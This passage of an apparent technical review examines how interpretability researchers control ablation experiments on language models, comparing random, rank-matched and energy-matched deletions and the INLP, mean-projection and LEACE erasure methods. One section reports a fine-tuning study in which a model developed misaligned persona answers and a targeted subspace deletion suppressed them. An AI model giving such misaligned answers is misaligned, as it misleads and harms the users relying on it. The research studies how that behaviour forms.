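The measured ratios followed this pattern, roughly doubling when the width doubled (a log-log regression of the ratio on width had a slope of 1.015). The ratio also depends on how one averages. Dividing the mean concept reduction by the mean random reduction gives about 950, well under half the median of the individual ratios.

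This can lead to false conclusions about models. In a pilot with seven concepts, Google's Gemma models had the highest ratio, 863, and Henry took this as a sign that they encode concepts more precisely. In the larger study, they had the lowest ratio of the four groups of models, about 1,250. Henry now rejects both readings because 250 sentence pairs were too few to estimate Gemma's directions well.

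The share of separation removed is a better statistic because its denominator is the model's separation before the deletion, which does not automatically shrink as the layer widens. A value of 66.3% means that about a third of the separation remains, whether the width is 512 or 5,120. The share removed by random directions is worth reporting alongside it, to show that deleting that many directions does little by itself.

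How often the concept direction beats its controls also does not depend on width. It beat all ten in every one of the 472 pairs. With ten draws, the smallest possible p-value for a single pair is 1/11, or about 0.09, so no pair is individually significant. But if concept directions were no different from random ones, only about 9% of pairs would produce this result. Henry excluded 21 pairs in which the targeted deletion did not reduce separation, mostly in two GPT-2 models. Counting all 21 as failures lowers the success rate to 96%.

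The experiment gives better evidence about the geometry of the activations than about what the models use. Deleting the direction between two group means removes all of the difference between those means at the layer where the direction was estimated. Henry deleted each direction at that layer or the next one, so a large drop in separation was likely before the experiment was run. Henry also designed a test of the models' output but did not run it.

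### One direction deleted at all 80 layers

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) measured behaviour directly, using 100 requests that conflict mildly with values commonly trained into language models, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of them by asking for clarification instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali took the difference at layer 40 between the mean activations before the two kinds of response, and deleted that direction at all 80 layers while the model wrote its answers.

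Jalal-Kamali fitted the direction on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves, so that neither direction was tested on the requests used to fit it. The two directions had a cosine of 0.82. The table gives how many of 50 requests the model answered with a clarifying question.

| Deletion | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
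| Fitted direction | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction | 19 | 23 |

In the first test, deleting the fitted direction moved 14 responses away from asking for clarification and 2 towards it. In the second, it moved 18 away and none towards it. The random deletion changed the classification of 4 responses in the first test and none in the second.

Deleting a random direction from every layer did change the wording of 42 of 50 texts in the first test and 44 of 50 in the second. The model always chose its most probable next token, so without the deletion it would have reproduced the original texts. The changes therefore confirm that the deletion took place, and Jalal-Kamali can attribute the stable rate to preserved behaviour rather than faulty code.

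Removing 0.012% of the squared length changes most texts because a long answer contains many close choices between tokens, and a single switch changes everything that follows. If each token had a 0.6% chance of switching, 84% of 300-token answers would change. The effect of a random deletion therefore depends on the outcome measured. An exact comparison of texts detects it easily, but the number of clarifying questions barely changes.

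### Four directions held out during training

In Nadaf's persona experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, the targeted projection reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of equal rank left it at 27.5%. After the random removal, the model still had high rates of misaligned answers on the same questions as before.

Unlike the other experiments, this one deleted the subspace during fine-tuning and switched the deletion off for the evaluation, so it tests whether the misalignment can form without the subspace. Nadaf also deleted the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers. This removed 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while random deletion left it 1.6% higher. The subspace was needed for the misalignment to develop under this training, but the finished model could still express much of the misalignment without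 the subspace.

The targeted projection also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The share of answers that followed the narrow training fell from 90.2% to 0.0%, far exceeding the five-point limit on the drop that Nadaf had set in advance. With the random subspace, the share was 89.4%. Part of the drop under the targeted projection comes from the measurement, because the same alignment score determines both outcomes. Nadaf also cannot rule out that the projection removed the model's ability to take on any character. The random control does not help rule this out, since it shows only that removing an arbitrary subspace does not have the same effect.

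Nadaf cautions that the control was a single random subspace, reused in three training runs. The results therefore do not show how much the effects of random subspaces differ. Such differences can matter. When *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) added one random direction to a model's activations, the rate of the behaviour under study shifted by 6.6 points. Nadaf's random subspace was probably less disruptive, because it removed on average only 0.08% of the activations' squared length at each layer. Even a subspace that removed three times as much would have removed less than 0.25%.

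The other caveat, the lack of an energy-matched control, is more serious, because any directions the model uses heavily might have had the same effect. Before the experiment, Nadaf checked that activations had more than a negligible component along the persona directions. For at least one direction, the typical component had to be at least 5% of the activation's length. That is 0.25% of the squared length, about 13 times the average for a random direction.

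*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) came closer to including the control that Nadaf's experiment lacked. It deleted 26 learned features associated with self-correction and, as a control, three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. Only the targeted deletion reduced self-correction.

### What beating the control shows

If removing k targeted directions has a clear effect and removing k random directions at the same layers does not, the effect depends on which directions are removed. In a wide layer, removing one or four random directions was already unlikely to have a clear effect, so this result adds little support for a claim about a particular concept.

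The comparison is worth running because a targeted deletion can still have no more effect than a random one. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) drew ten random directions for each model it tested. In Qwen3-14B, random deletion changed the outcome about as much as the targeted deletion did, so without the control, the effect of the targeted deletion would have looked specific to its target.

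A direction can pass a random-direction control for reasons unrelated to its supposed meaning. It may have more energy than a random direction, or it may encode something correlated with the concept. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes uniformly random directions as a geometric null that preserves only scale. Such directions do not reproduce the spread of real activations or the procedure that fitted the target. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a negative control that comes closer to the fitting procedure, deleting a fitted direction that had failed its validation test.

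An energy-matched control is stricter, and in some experiments it has a larger effect than the target direction. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests edits meant to stop language models from revealing personal information, random directions of matched magnitude sometimes disrupted predictions more than the selected direction did.

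## Removing many directions to erase a concept

When deleting one direction does no harm, the concept may still be readable from the rest of the activation. An experimenter can keep deleting directions until no probe can detect the concept, but the random control must then delete equally many random directions, which makes it more destructive too. Jiang measured both effects in small sequence models, where erasing a concept often required deleting most of the layer's directions. Mean projection and LEACE, two alternatives to INLP, need to delete far fewer.

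### The refit check

In a refit check, the experimenter trains a new probe on the ablated activations and compares its accuracy with the original probe's. Retesting the original probe is not enough, because the ablation deletes the direction it uses.

Jiang gives the example of an activation that stores a binary value y twice, h = (y, y). After an ablation deletes the first copy, a new probe can still read y from the second. The network's accuracy stays the same if its later layers also read the second copy, and collapses if they read the first. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because the ablation never removed it.

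Jiang ran the check on four-layer models of width 128 with five architectures: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which, like recurrent networks, carry a running state along the sequence. Each model learned one of three tasks, answering after every token. In Parity, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, it is which of six possible arrangements three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations. In Dyck, it is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10.

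The 60 models came from four training runs per combination. After one direction was deleted, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of them. The other two were Mamba models on Parity, and the score dropped a lot in only one of them. Deleting all of a probe's weight directions at once also did not stop a new probe from recovering the concept.

Deleting one direction reduced the models' own accuracy on Dyck by close to a third, although the new probe had lost nothing. On Parity and S3, the main results show losses between 0 and 4.9%, which a researcher might take as evidence that the models ignore the direction. An appendix reports much larger one-direction losses on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and does not explain the difference. The refit result undermines conclusions drawn from either the large or the small losses, because the information was still there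 in both cases.

### INLP inside the running model

To remove the remaining copies, Jiang runs INLP on one layer's stored activations, removing one direction per round until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions are gone. The number of directions removed is k\*. Jiang then runs the model with this k\*-dimensional subspace deleted at that layer, so all later computation uses the ablated activations. As a control, Jiang runs the model again with a random subspace of the same rank deleted at the same layer.

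Guessing is right half the time on Parity but only one time in eleven on Dyck, so raw losses of accuracy are not comparable between tasks. Jiang therefore reports the relative drop:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

A relative drop of zero means no damage, and one means the model has fallen to chance. A Parity model whose accuracy falls from 99% to 74.5% has a relative drop of 0.5, because it has lost 24.5 of its 49 points above chance.

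The probe and the ablation must also act on the same vector. This is easy to get wrong in Mamba because each block returns its output and the residual stream separately, before adding them. A probe trained on the returned stream therefore misses that block's output. In the pretrained Mamba, the streams with and without that output differed by 31% of the activation's length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

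The choice of layer can matter just as much. On Dyck, probes reach perfect accuracy at several consecutive layers, so the layer picked as best can change from one training run to the next. In the four-layer Mamba, deleting one direction gave a relative drop of 0.12 to 0.14 at one such layer and zero at the next. Jiang uses the shallowest layer where probe accuracy is within half a point of its maximum.

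### Parity and S3

On these two tasks, the model usually loses most of its accuracy after INLP but almost none after random deletion. The table gives averages over four training runs. Chance accuracy for the new probe is 0.50 on Parity and 0.17 on S3.

| Task | Model | Directions deleted (k\*) | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
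| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S3 | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| S3 | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| S3 | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S3 | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| S3 | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

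The random column is surprising because these deletions remove up to 78% of the layer. BERT lost 40% of its word-prediction accuracy after a random deletion of similar size. The number of possible answers probably explains much of the difference. BERT chooses from a whole vocabulary, whereas these models choose between two or six answers, so a small surviving part of the signal can be enough to choose correctly.

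The large INLP drops are not very surprising. In most of these models, the answer first becomes readable at the last layer, which is followed only by the final normalisation and the output layer. The probe's target is the same label that the model has to output, so INLP deletes the answer just before the output layer uses it. This should hurt almost any accurate model. The experiment confirms that INLP finds directions the output layer depends on, but it gives little evidence about how earlier layers compute parity.

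The refit check is still needed after INLP, and the LSTM on Parity is an example. The model lost 96.5% of its accuracy above chance, yet a new probe still predicted parity correctly 86% of the time. As in the two-coordinate example, this drop cannot show that the model needs the information, because much of it survived. Only three of the ten combinations in the table reached chance before the 100-direction limit.

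Mamba on Parity has the opposite problem. Its average drop of 0.46 has a standard deviation of 0.40 across runs. In one run, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the final normalisation could make readable again.

### Brackets and the need for a shared k

On Dyck, INLP reached the 100-direction limit in every run, and deleting 100 random directions is also destructive. The table compares relative drops at 32 and 100 directions.

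| Model | INLP, k = 32 | Random, k = 32 | INLP, k = 100 | Random, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.829 | 0.038 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Mamba | 0.564 | 0.032 | 0.699 | 0.307 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.672 | 0.010 | 0.850 | 0.354 |
| LSTM | 0.571 | 0.281 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.140 | 0.904 | 0.641 |

In the transformer, the gap between INLP and random deletion falls from 0.79 at 32 directions to 0.35 at 100, because INLP does most of its damage by 32 directions and random deletion does most of its damage after that. The gap narrows in all five models, so a comparison at 100 directions alone would make the INLP subspace look less different from a random one than it does at 32.

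On S3, deleting more directions gives a clearer result. For the GRU, INLP's relative drop grows from 0.253 at 32 directions to 0.853 at 100, while the random control reaches only 0.028. No single number of directions suits every task, so Jiang plots the damage from INLP and from random deletion against the number of directions deleted. The plot shows where random deletion starts to do harm, which on Dyck is just past 32 directions.

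Comparisons between models also need to use the same k. Some models in the study reached chance after about 70 directions were removed, and others had not reached it after 100. If each model uses its own k\*, a difference between their drops, or between their controls, may reflect only the number of directions removed.

The shared k of 32 is far too small to erase the bracket count. The result at 32 shows that the model depends on those directions more than on random ones, but a new probe can still recover the count. Even after 100 directions were removed, new probes scored between 0.31 and 0.45.

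Part of that remainder may come from the definition of chance. Jiang sets chance at 1/11, or 9%, but some bracket counts are more common than others, and a baseline that uses only a token's position is right 24% of the time. If INLP runs until a probe's accuracy falls to 9%, it may never stop, even when no information about the brackets is left. A better stopping point would be the accuracy of always guessing the most common count.

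### Partial erasure in pretrained models

Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models of width 768, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The limit was now 256 directions, a third of the layer's dimensions. The ± figures are standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs.

| Task | Model | Probe accuracy, before and after | Relative drop, INLP | Relative drop, random |
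|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.98, 0.54 | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.98, 0.64 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Dyck | Pythia-160M | 0.99, 0.42 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.15 |
| Dyck | Mamba-130M | 0.99, 0.49 | 0.71 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.09 |

As in the small models, the INLP and control drops are clearly separated on Parity, while the control is more destructive on Dyck. But the erasure reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so Jiang treats the INLP drops as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. Results also vary widely between runs. Pythia's average drop on Parity comes from four runs with a standard deviation of 0.35, so it could easily be off by 0.3 or more, though it would still be far above the control.

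Deleting a probe's directions does not always do more damage than deleting random ones. On Parity, Jiang deleted the single direction of a two-class probe, one layer at a time. This did no more damage than deleting a random direction in 22 of Mamba's 24 layers and 10 of Pythia's 12, and it did clearly more only in the last two or three layers. On Dyck, where the probe has ten directions, deleting them did more damage than deleting random ones, starting at the second layer in Pythia and the fourteenth in Mamba.

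The largest drop also did not occur at the layer where the probe was most accurate. Pythia's Dyck probe was most accurate at the last layer, where deleting one direction caused a relative drop of 19%, but the largest drop was 30%, four layers earlier. In Mamba, the drop was 0.7% at the layer with the most accurate probe and 46% four layers earlier. An experimenter who ablates only the layer where the probe is most accurate could therefore miss most of the effect.

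### Equalising the means

INLP needs many rounds partly because of how its classifiers determine which directions to delete. A support vector machine, one of the classifiers INLP uses, finds the widest gap between two groups, so its direction depends only on the points near the gap. Deleting that direction may leave most of the two groups separated. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposes mean projection, which instead deletes the direction between the group means. The means depend on every point, and they coincide after the deletion.

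In the two-coordinate example, the mean is (0, 0) for the group with y = 0 and (1, 1) for the group with y = 1. The direction between these means is diagonal, so a single mean projection removes both copies of y. On word vectors, one mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level that INLP took 14 rounds to reach.

*LEACE* proves that a concept is linearly erased exactly when all groups have the same mean activation. A linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's mean activation. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average output. If all groups share one mean, they also share one average output, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess on cross-entropy, the group means must be equal.

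The guarantee applies to average loss, and other measures can still detect a difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that groups with equal means can differ in how a linear score ranks their members. Suppose every member of one group scores 0, while 90% of the other group score 1 and the rest score −9. Both means are 0, but if the groups are the same size, a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of the members correctly.

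Nonlinear probes can also recover a concept after mean projection. In the word-vector experiment, a small neural network still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy after this projection, compared with 85.0% after INLP. However, *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) says that linear projections seem to work well in practice even against nonlinear predictors.

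### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Mean projection can remove more than necessary. Suppose an activation has the coordinates (a, a + z), where z is the concept and a and z are each independently 1 or −1. The group means differ only in the second coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to zero and leaves (a, 0). Subtracting z would also erase the concept, but would leave (a, a). That edit has half the mean squared size and keeps a in both coordinates.

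*LEACE* finds this smaller edit with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects the whitened activation onto the subspace that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result removes the part of the activation that the concept predicts. Among all linear edits that equalise the group means, this one has the smallest mean squared change. The edit is generally not an orthogonal projection.

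For K labels, LEACE and mean projection both need to remove at most K − 1 directions, because K means can differ along at most K − 1 directions. INLP has no such limit. *LEACE* removed 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT by reducing the rank by 17. INLP reduced the rank by 360, and a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. Deleting it with LEACE before layer 8 barely changed accuracy, and the largest drop came at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, possibly because it also removed hundreds of other directions.

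A further experiment suggests that INLP's later rounds act much like random deletion. Running 35 rounds of INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of that gain came after the gender classifier had fallen close to chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* therefore replaced the later rounds with deletions of random directions drawn from the span of the data. One mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave an average correlation of 0.478, and eight INLP rounds followed by 27 random deletions gave 0.486. The improvement seems to come from reducing the number of dimensions and has little to do with gender.

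### Smaller deletions in BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared all three methods in amnesic probing of BERT's final layer. The table gives the percentage of words predicted correctly in the unmasked setting, where the intact model scored 94.1%.

| Property | Method | Directions | Targeted | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Dependency labels | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
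| Dependency labels | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

When at most 45 directions are removed, removing random ones lowers performance by less than half a point, so almost all of the targeted loss must depend on which directions were chosen. With INLP, the random controls for dependency labels and fine tags were enough to destroy the model's performance. For coarse tags, INLP lowered performance by 17 points more than its control did, compared with a 7-point gap for mean projection, but the INLP control itself lost 4 points.

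The smaller deletions also do less damage to other information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model back the correct dependency labels and retrained its output layer, accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP. Deleting coarse tags reduced accuracy most where grammar matters most. Accuracy on determiners dropped by 68 points with mean projection and with LEACE, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

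These results come from single runs on three properties, and the test of the erasure may have underestimated how much information was still readable. After mean projection, a classifier for coarse tags scored 24%, below the 32% that always guessing the most common tag would score. A well-trained new probe should do at least as well as that guess.

Even at a smaller rank, mean projection removes more of the activation than random deletion does. For fine tags, the average cosine between the original and ablated activations was 0.80 after mean projection, which corresponds to removing about 36% of the squared length. Deleting 45 random directions removes about 6%. Removing 36% at random would take about 276 directions, and BERT's accuracy was still 89.7% after 264 were deleted. The size of the deletion therefore explains only a small part of the fall to 65.4%.

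Mean projection did more damage than LEACE for all three properties, although both aim to remove the same information and have nearly identical controls. A random control cannot show which method's damage is closer to the effect of losing the concept. *LEACE* reports the same problem on a larger scale, after erasing part of speech at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, the loss was 0.69 bits per byte both before and after random erasure. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method that is the same as mean projection when the concept has two values. A researcher who ran only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

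LEACE may also overestimate it. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 that a model would get from word frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that, so the erasure must also have disrupted something else. Random erasure raised the loss only to 0.63, so it did not reveal the extra disruption.

### A frozen probe can fail without erasure

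Some studies test an erasure only with the original probe. *Beyond Accuracy* shows how misleading this can be. It used mathematics problems translated into eleven languages and four models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each model, researchers computed the average activation for each language and deleted the ten directions that separate those averages. They then tried to identify the language with a frozen probe, trained on the intact activations, and a new probe, trained on the ablated ones. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent. Chance is about 9%.

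| Model | New classifier, language directions deleted | Frozen classifier, language directions deleted | Frozen classifier, high-variance directions deleted | Frozen classifier, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 100 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 100 | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100 |

In three of the models, the frozen classifier failed after the targeted deletion but still worked after the random control. New classifiers, however, scored at least 99.7% at every layer and rank tested, even after the deletion of 100 directions fitted in a different way. Without this refit, the targeted deletion would have looked like a successful and specific erasure. Deleting the ten directions of highest variance, which were fitted without language labels, damaged the frozen classifier about as much,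 so the failure was not specific to language.

Edits along the language directions could still change what a model wrote. In Qwen2.5-7B, the experimenters weakened the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it in the later ones. The most accurate setting raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share of answers in the requested language from 99.8% to 80.6%.

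Language information probably survived because the experimenters fitted the ten directions on one set of problems and tested them on another. Removing ten directions is enough to equalise eleven language averages on the fitting data, but the theorem about equal means applies to the new problems only if the averages are equal there too. On those problems, the directions accounted for as little as 24% of the squared difference between translations at some layers, so the averages could remain far apart. A refit check should therefore use the same kind of input as the behavioural test.

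## Matching how much of the activation is removed

A rank-matched control often removes much less of the activation than the targeted ablation does. The targeted ablation may do more damage for that reason alone, and Nadaf could not rule this out for the persona subspace. An energy-matched control removes the same amount as the targeted ablation, but it has to alter the deletion in some other way to do so.

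### Removed energy

In the notation for projection ablation, the removed energy of a subspace is

E(Q) = mean of |QQᵀh|²

Suppose a target subspace of rank 10 holds 20% of the mean energy across inputs in a layer of width 4,096. A random subspace of rank 10 holds on average 10/4,096, or 0.24%, of the layer's energy, which is 82 times less. Deleting the target typically subtracts a vector 45% as long as the activation, while deleting the random subspace subtracts one 5% as long.

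A layer can contain such a target without being extremely anisotropic. *DecodeShare* models an activation as a few strong components plus noise of equal variance in every direction. In that model, ten directions hold 20% of the energy if each has about 102 times the variance of an ordinary direction. *DecodeShare* also proves that the k directions of highest variance hold at least k/d of the energy, and exactly k/d only if the activations are isotropic. A method that picks directions for their high variance will therefore almost always find a target with more energy than its random controls.

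A random subspace contains k/d of the energy on average, so a target subspace of the same rank can contain at most d/k times as much. This limit is 410 for ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, but only 2.9 for the 264 directions that amnesic probing deleted from BERT. Energy matching therefore matters most when the ablation removes few directions.

The average in E(Q) can hide large differences between inputs. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Such massive activations usually occur in a fixed coordinate at the first token of a text. If one token in a thousand has 10,000 times the squared length of the others, it contributes 91% of the total energy. A control that matches the target's mean energy might match it only at that token. Matching the removed length at every token separately avoids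 this.

The energy also has to be measured on the activations that the experiment will change. A language model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. *DecodeShare* fitted 48 directions to activations from each phase, then deleted each set while the model wrote. Deleting the writing-phase directions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points over seven tasks. Deleting the reading-phase directions raised it by 0.2 points, about the same as deleting random directions. The experimenters kept rank and strength equal, so the reading-phase directions may have done no harm because they hold little energy during writing.

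### Ways to match

An experimenter can rescale a deletion by multiplying the subtracted part by a strength α:

h′ = h − αQQᵀh

This multiplies the removed energy by α². The table shows how a control could match the rank-10 target in the example.

| Control | Directions | Strength | Energy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rank-matched | 10 | 1 | 0.24% |
| Random, scaled up | 10 | 9.05 | 20% |
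| Random, more directions | 819 | 1 | 20% |
| Other high-variance directions | 10 | 1 | 20%, if the layer has them |

Scaling up the control keeps the ranks equal, but a strength of 1 already deletes the whole component. At a strength of 9, the component becomes −8 times its original value. If it normally varies around zero, a typical value is then eight standard deviations from the mean. The control now mostly adds a long vector that the later layers have never received, so it no longer works as a deletion.

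Deleting 819 directions at full strength avoids the reversal. If a random deletion curve is available, this control needs no new experiment, because the curve already shows the damage at that rank. BERT, for example, lost only 1.4 points of accuracy when 17% of its final layer was missing. However, this control spreads the change over 82 times as many directions as the target does. If later layers suppress small disturbances along many features, as the work on activation plateaus suggests, the control may cause too little damage for a fair comparison.

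Ablating other directions of similar variance would match both rank and energy, but such directions may not exist. If the target consists of the ten directions of highest variance, no other ten perpendicular directions can hold more energy, and usually none hold as much. Random sampling is also unlikely to find a match. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, none of 500 random directions had as much variance as the fitted one.

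One can construct a match by mixing a random direction with a dominant one, but deleting the resulting direction, like deleting the scaled control, mostly adds to the activation. For example, in a layer like the one in Qwen2.5-7B where a single coordinate has 59% of the variance, a target direction might have 2%. A control direction with 3.4% of its squared length in the dominant coordinate, and the rest in a random direction, would also have about 2%. Deleting this control removes only 3% of the dominant coordinate's value, but it also writes a copy of that value, at 18% of its size, along the random direction, which previously held almost nothing.

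Covariance-based controls draw random directions, favoring those along which the activations vary most. *SteerCheck*, which audits vectors added to activations to steer a model, uses a simple version. It sums the eight directions of highest variance with random Gaussian weights and rescales the result to length one. A fuller version draws a random vector with the same covariance as the activations. Neither version matches the energy of a particular target. In the Qwen-like layer, if the remaining variance is spread thinly, a direction drawn from the full covariance would hold about 24% of the variance on average, 12 times as much as the target.

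That excess is easier to correct than a shortage, because a strength of about 0.3 would bring the control down to the target's energy without reversing anything. The drawback is that directions drawn this way can be nearly identical, as Reblitz-Richardson found for most of them in Qwen2.5-7B.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to match the length of the deleted vector. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a long learned list. The control picks random features to delete until their combined vector is as long as the target's, within a set tolerance. This matches the size of the deletion without reversing any component, but the number of deleted features can differ from the target's.

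### Whether high-variance directions are neutral

A control made of high-variance directions is too strict if the network depends on those directions. Much of the evidence for this dependence comes from studies of outlier dimensions. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) defines these as coordinates with at least five times the average variance. The largest variance was about 3,512 in GPT-2, compared with 4.87 in BERT.

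Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, then classified the same inputs by applying a threshold to the coordinate with the highest variance. On average, this reduced performance by only 2.9% for GPT-2, but by 16.3% for BERT and 19.2% for RoBERTa. The highest-variance coordinate was not always the best one to use. On one task, using BERT's largest outlier dimension lost more than 22% of the full model's performance, while using its fifth largest lost only 0.56%.

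Those results show that a coordinate contains enough information for a task, but not that the model uses it. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) tests this more directly by setting the outlier dimensions of the last layer to zero. This strongly changed language models' predictions, whereas zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. The study concludes that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens.

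Models also seem to recreate outliers that are not needed for storage. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The models recreated the usual first-token outlier in that channel, and pressure to keep it sparse made the outlier larger. The study takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function.

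But high-variance directions can also matter less than random ones. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the variance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, fixed the activations at their average values along these two directions, and the model's predictions did not get worse. Quemy also added vectors of equal length along different directions and measured the change in the output by KL divergence. The change averaged 0.12 nats for the eight directions of highest variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive.

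A variance-matched control in that layer would therefore be too lenient. The contrast with the outlier study may arise partly because Quemy kept the average values, while zeroing removes them. Experimenters who keep the averages should match the variance removed, because E(Q) also includes the constant offset.

The location of high-variance directions also differs between models. Quemy found the same concentration in the middle layers of Qwen models, but not in their final layers or anywhere in Pythia-70M. An experimenter therefore cannot know whether a variance-matched control is strict or lenient without testing it in the layer under study.

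### Directions shared between tasks

*DecodeShare* tested whether language models use a common set of directions for many tasks. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the experimenters collected activations from layer 10 while the model wrote answers, and computed the directions of highest variance across all tasks. They kept a direction if it accounted for at least 0.1% of the retained variance in at least eight tasks. This left a little over 100 of the 4,096 directions.

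This selection favours high-energy directions, so the experimenters built two energy-matched controls from the directions they had not selected. One control scales up the deletion at a fixed rank, and the other deletes more directions at full strength. The table gives percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options. The intact model scored 51.7. The last column gives the number of directions in brackets.

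| Strength of targeted deletion | Shared directions | Scaled control | Larger control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 50.5 (197) |
| 0.75 | 38.6 | 51.1 | 51.8 (649) |
| 1 | 21.7 | 47.8 | 54.0 (1,843) |
| 1.25 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 50.9 (2,705) |
| 1.5 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 50.9 (2,705) |

Fully deleting the shared directions reduced accuracy almost to chance, while neither control reduced it by more than four points. The results were similar on ARC-Challenge, where the shared deletion lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 27.0%, and on OpenBookQA, where it lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 27.2%. The controls lowered accuracy by at most 6.4 points on these two sets. The amount of energy removed cannot alone explain the gaps between the shared deletion and the controls. On StrategyQA, however, the shared deletion lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while the controls lowered it by 4.0 and 6.3. On AQuA, the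 intact model was already below chance, so no deletion could lower accuracy much further.

Damage also did not rise in proportion to the energy removed. Halving the shared component removes a quarter of the energy that full deletion removes, but it caused only 5% of the damage on CommonsenseQA. Weakening the target ablation to match a low-energy control could therefore hide a real effect.

The scaled control becomes hard to interpret at higher strengths. A set of 126 unselected directions had enough energy to match the targeted deletion at a strength of 0.25 but not at 0.5, so those directions held between 6% and 25% of the shared subspace's energy. If the scaled control used them, it needed a strength between 2 and 4 to match full deletion, and between 3 and 6 to match a targeted strength of 1.5. Strengths this high reverse the components. The control's fall to 24.0% probably reflects activations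 far outside their normal range, and is weak evidence of what those directions do in the intact model.

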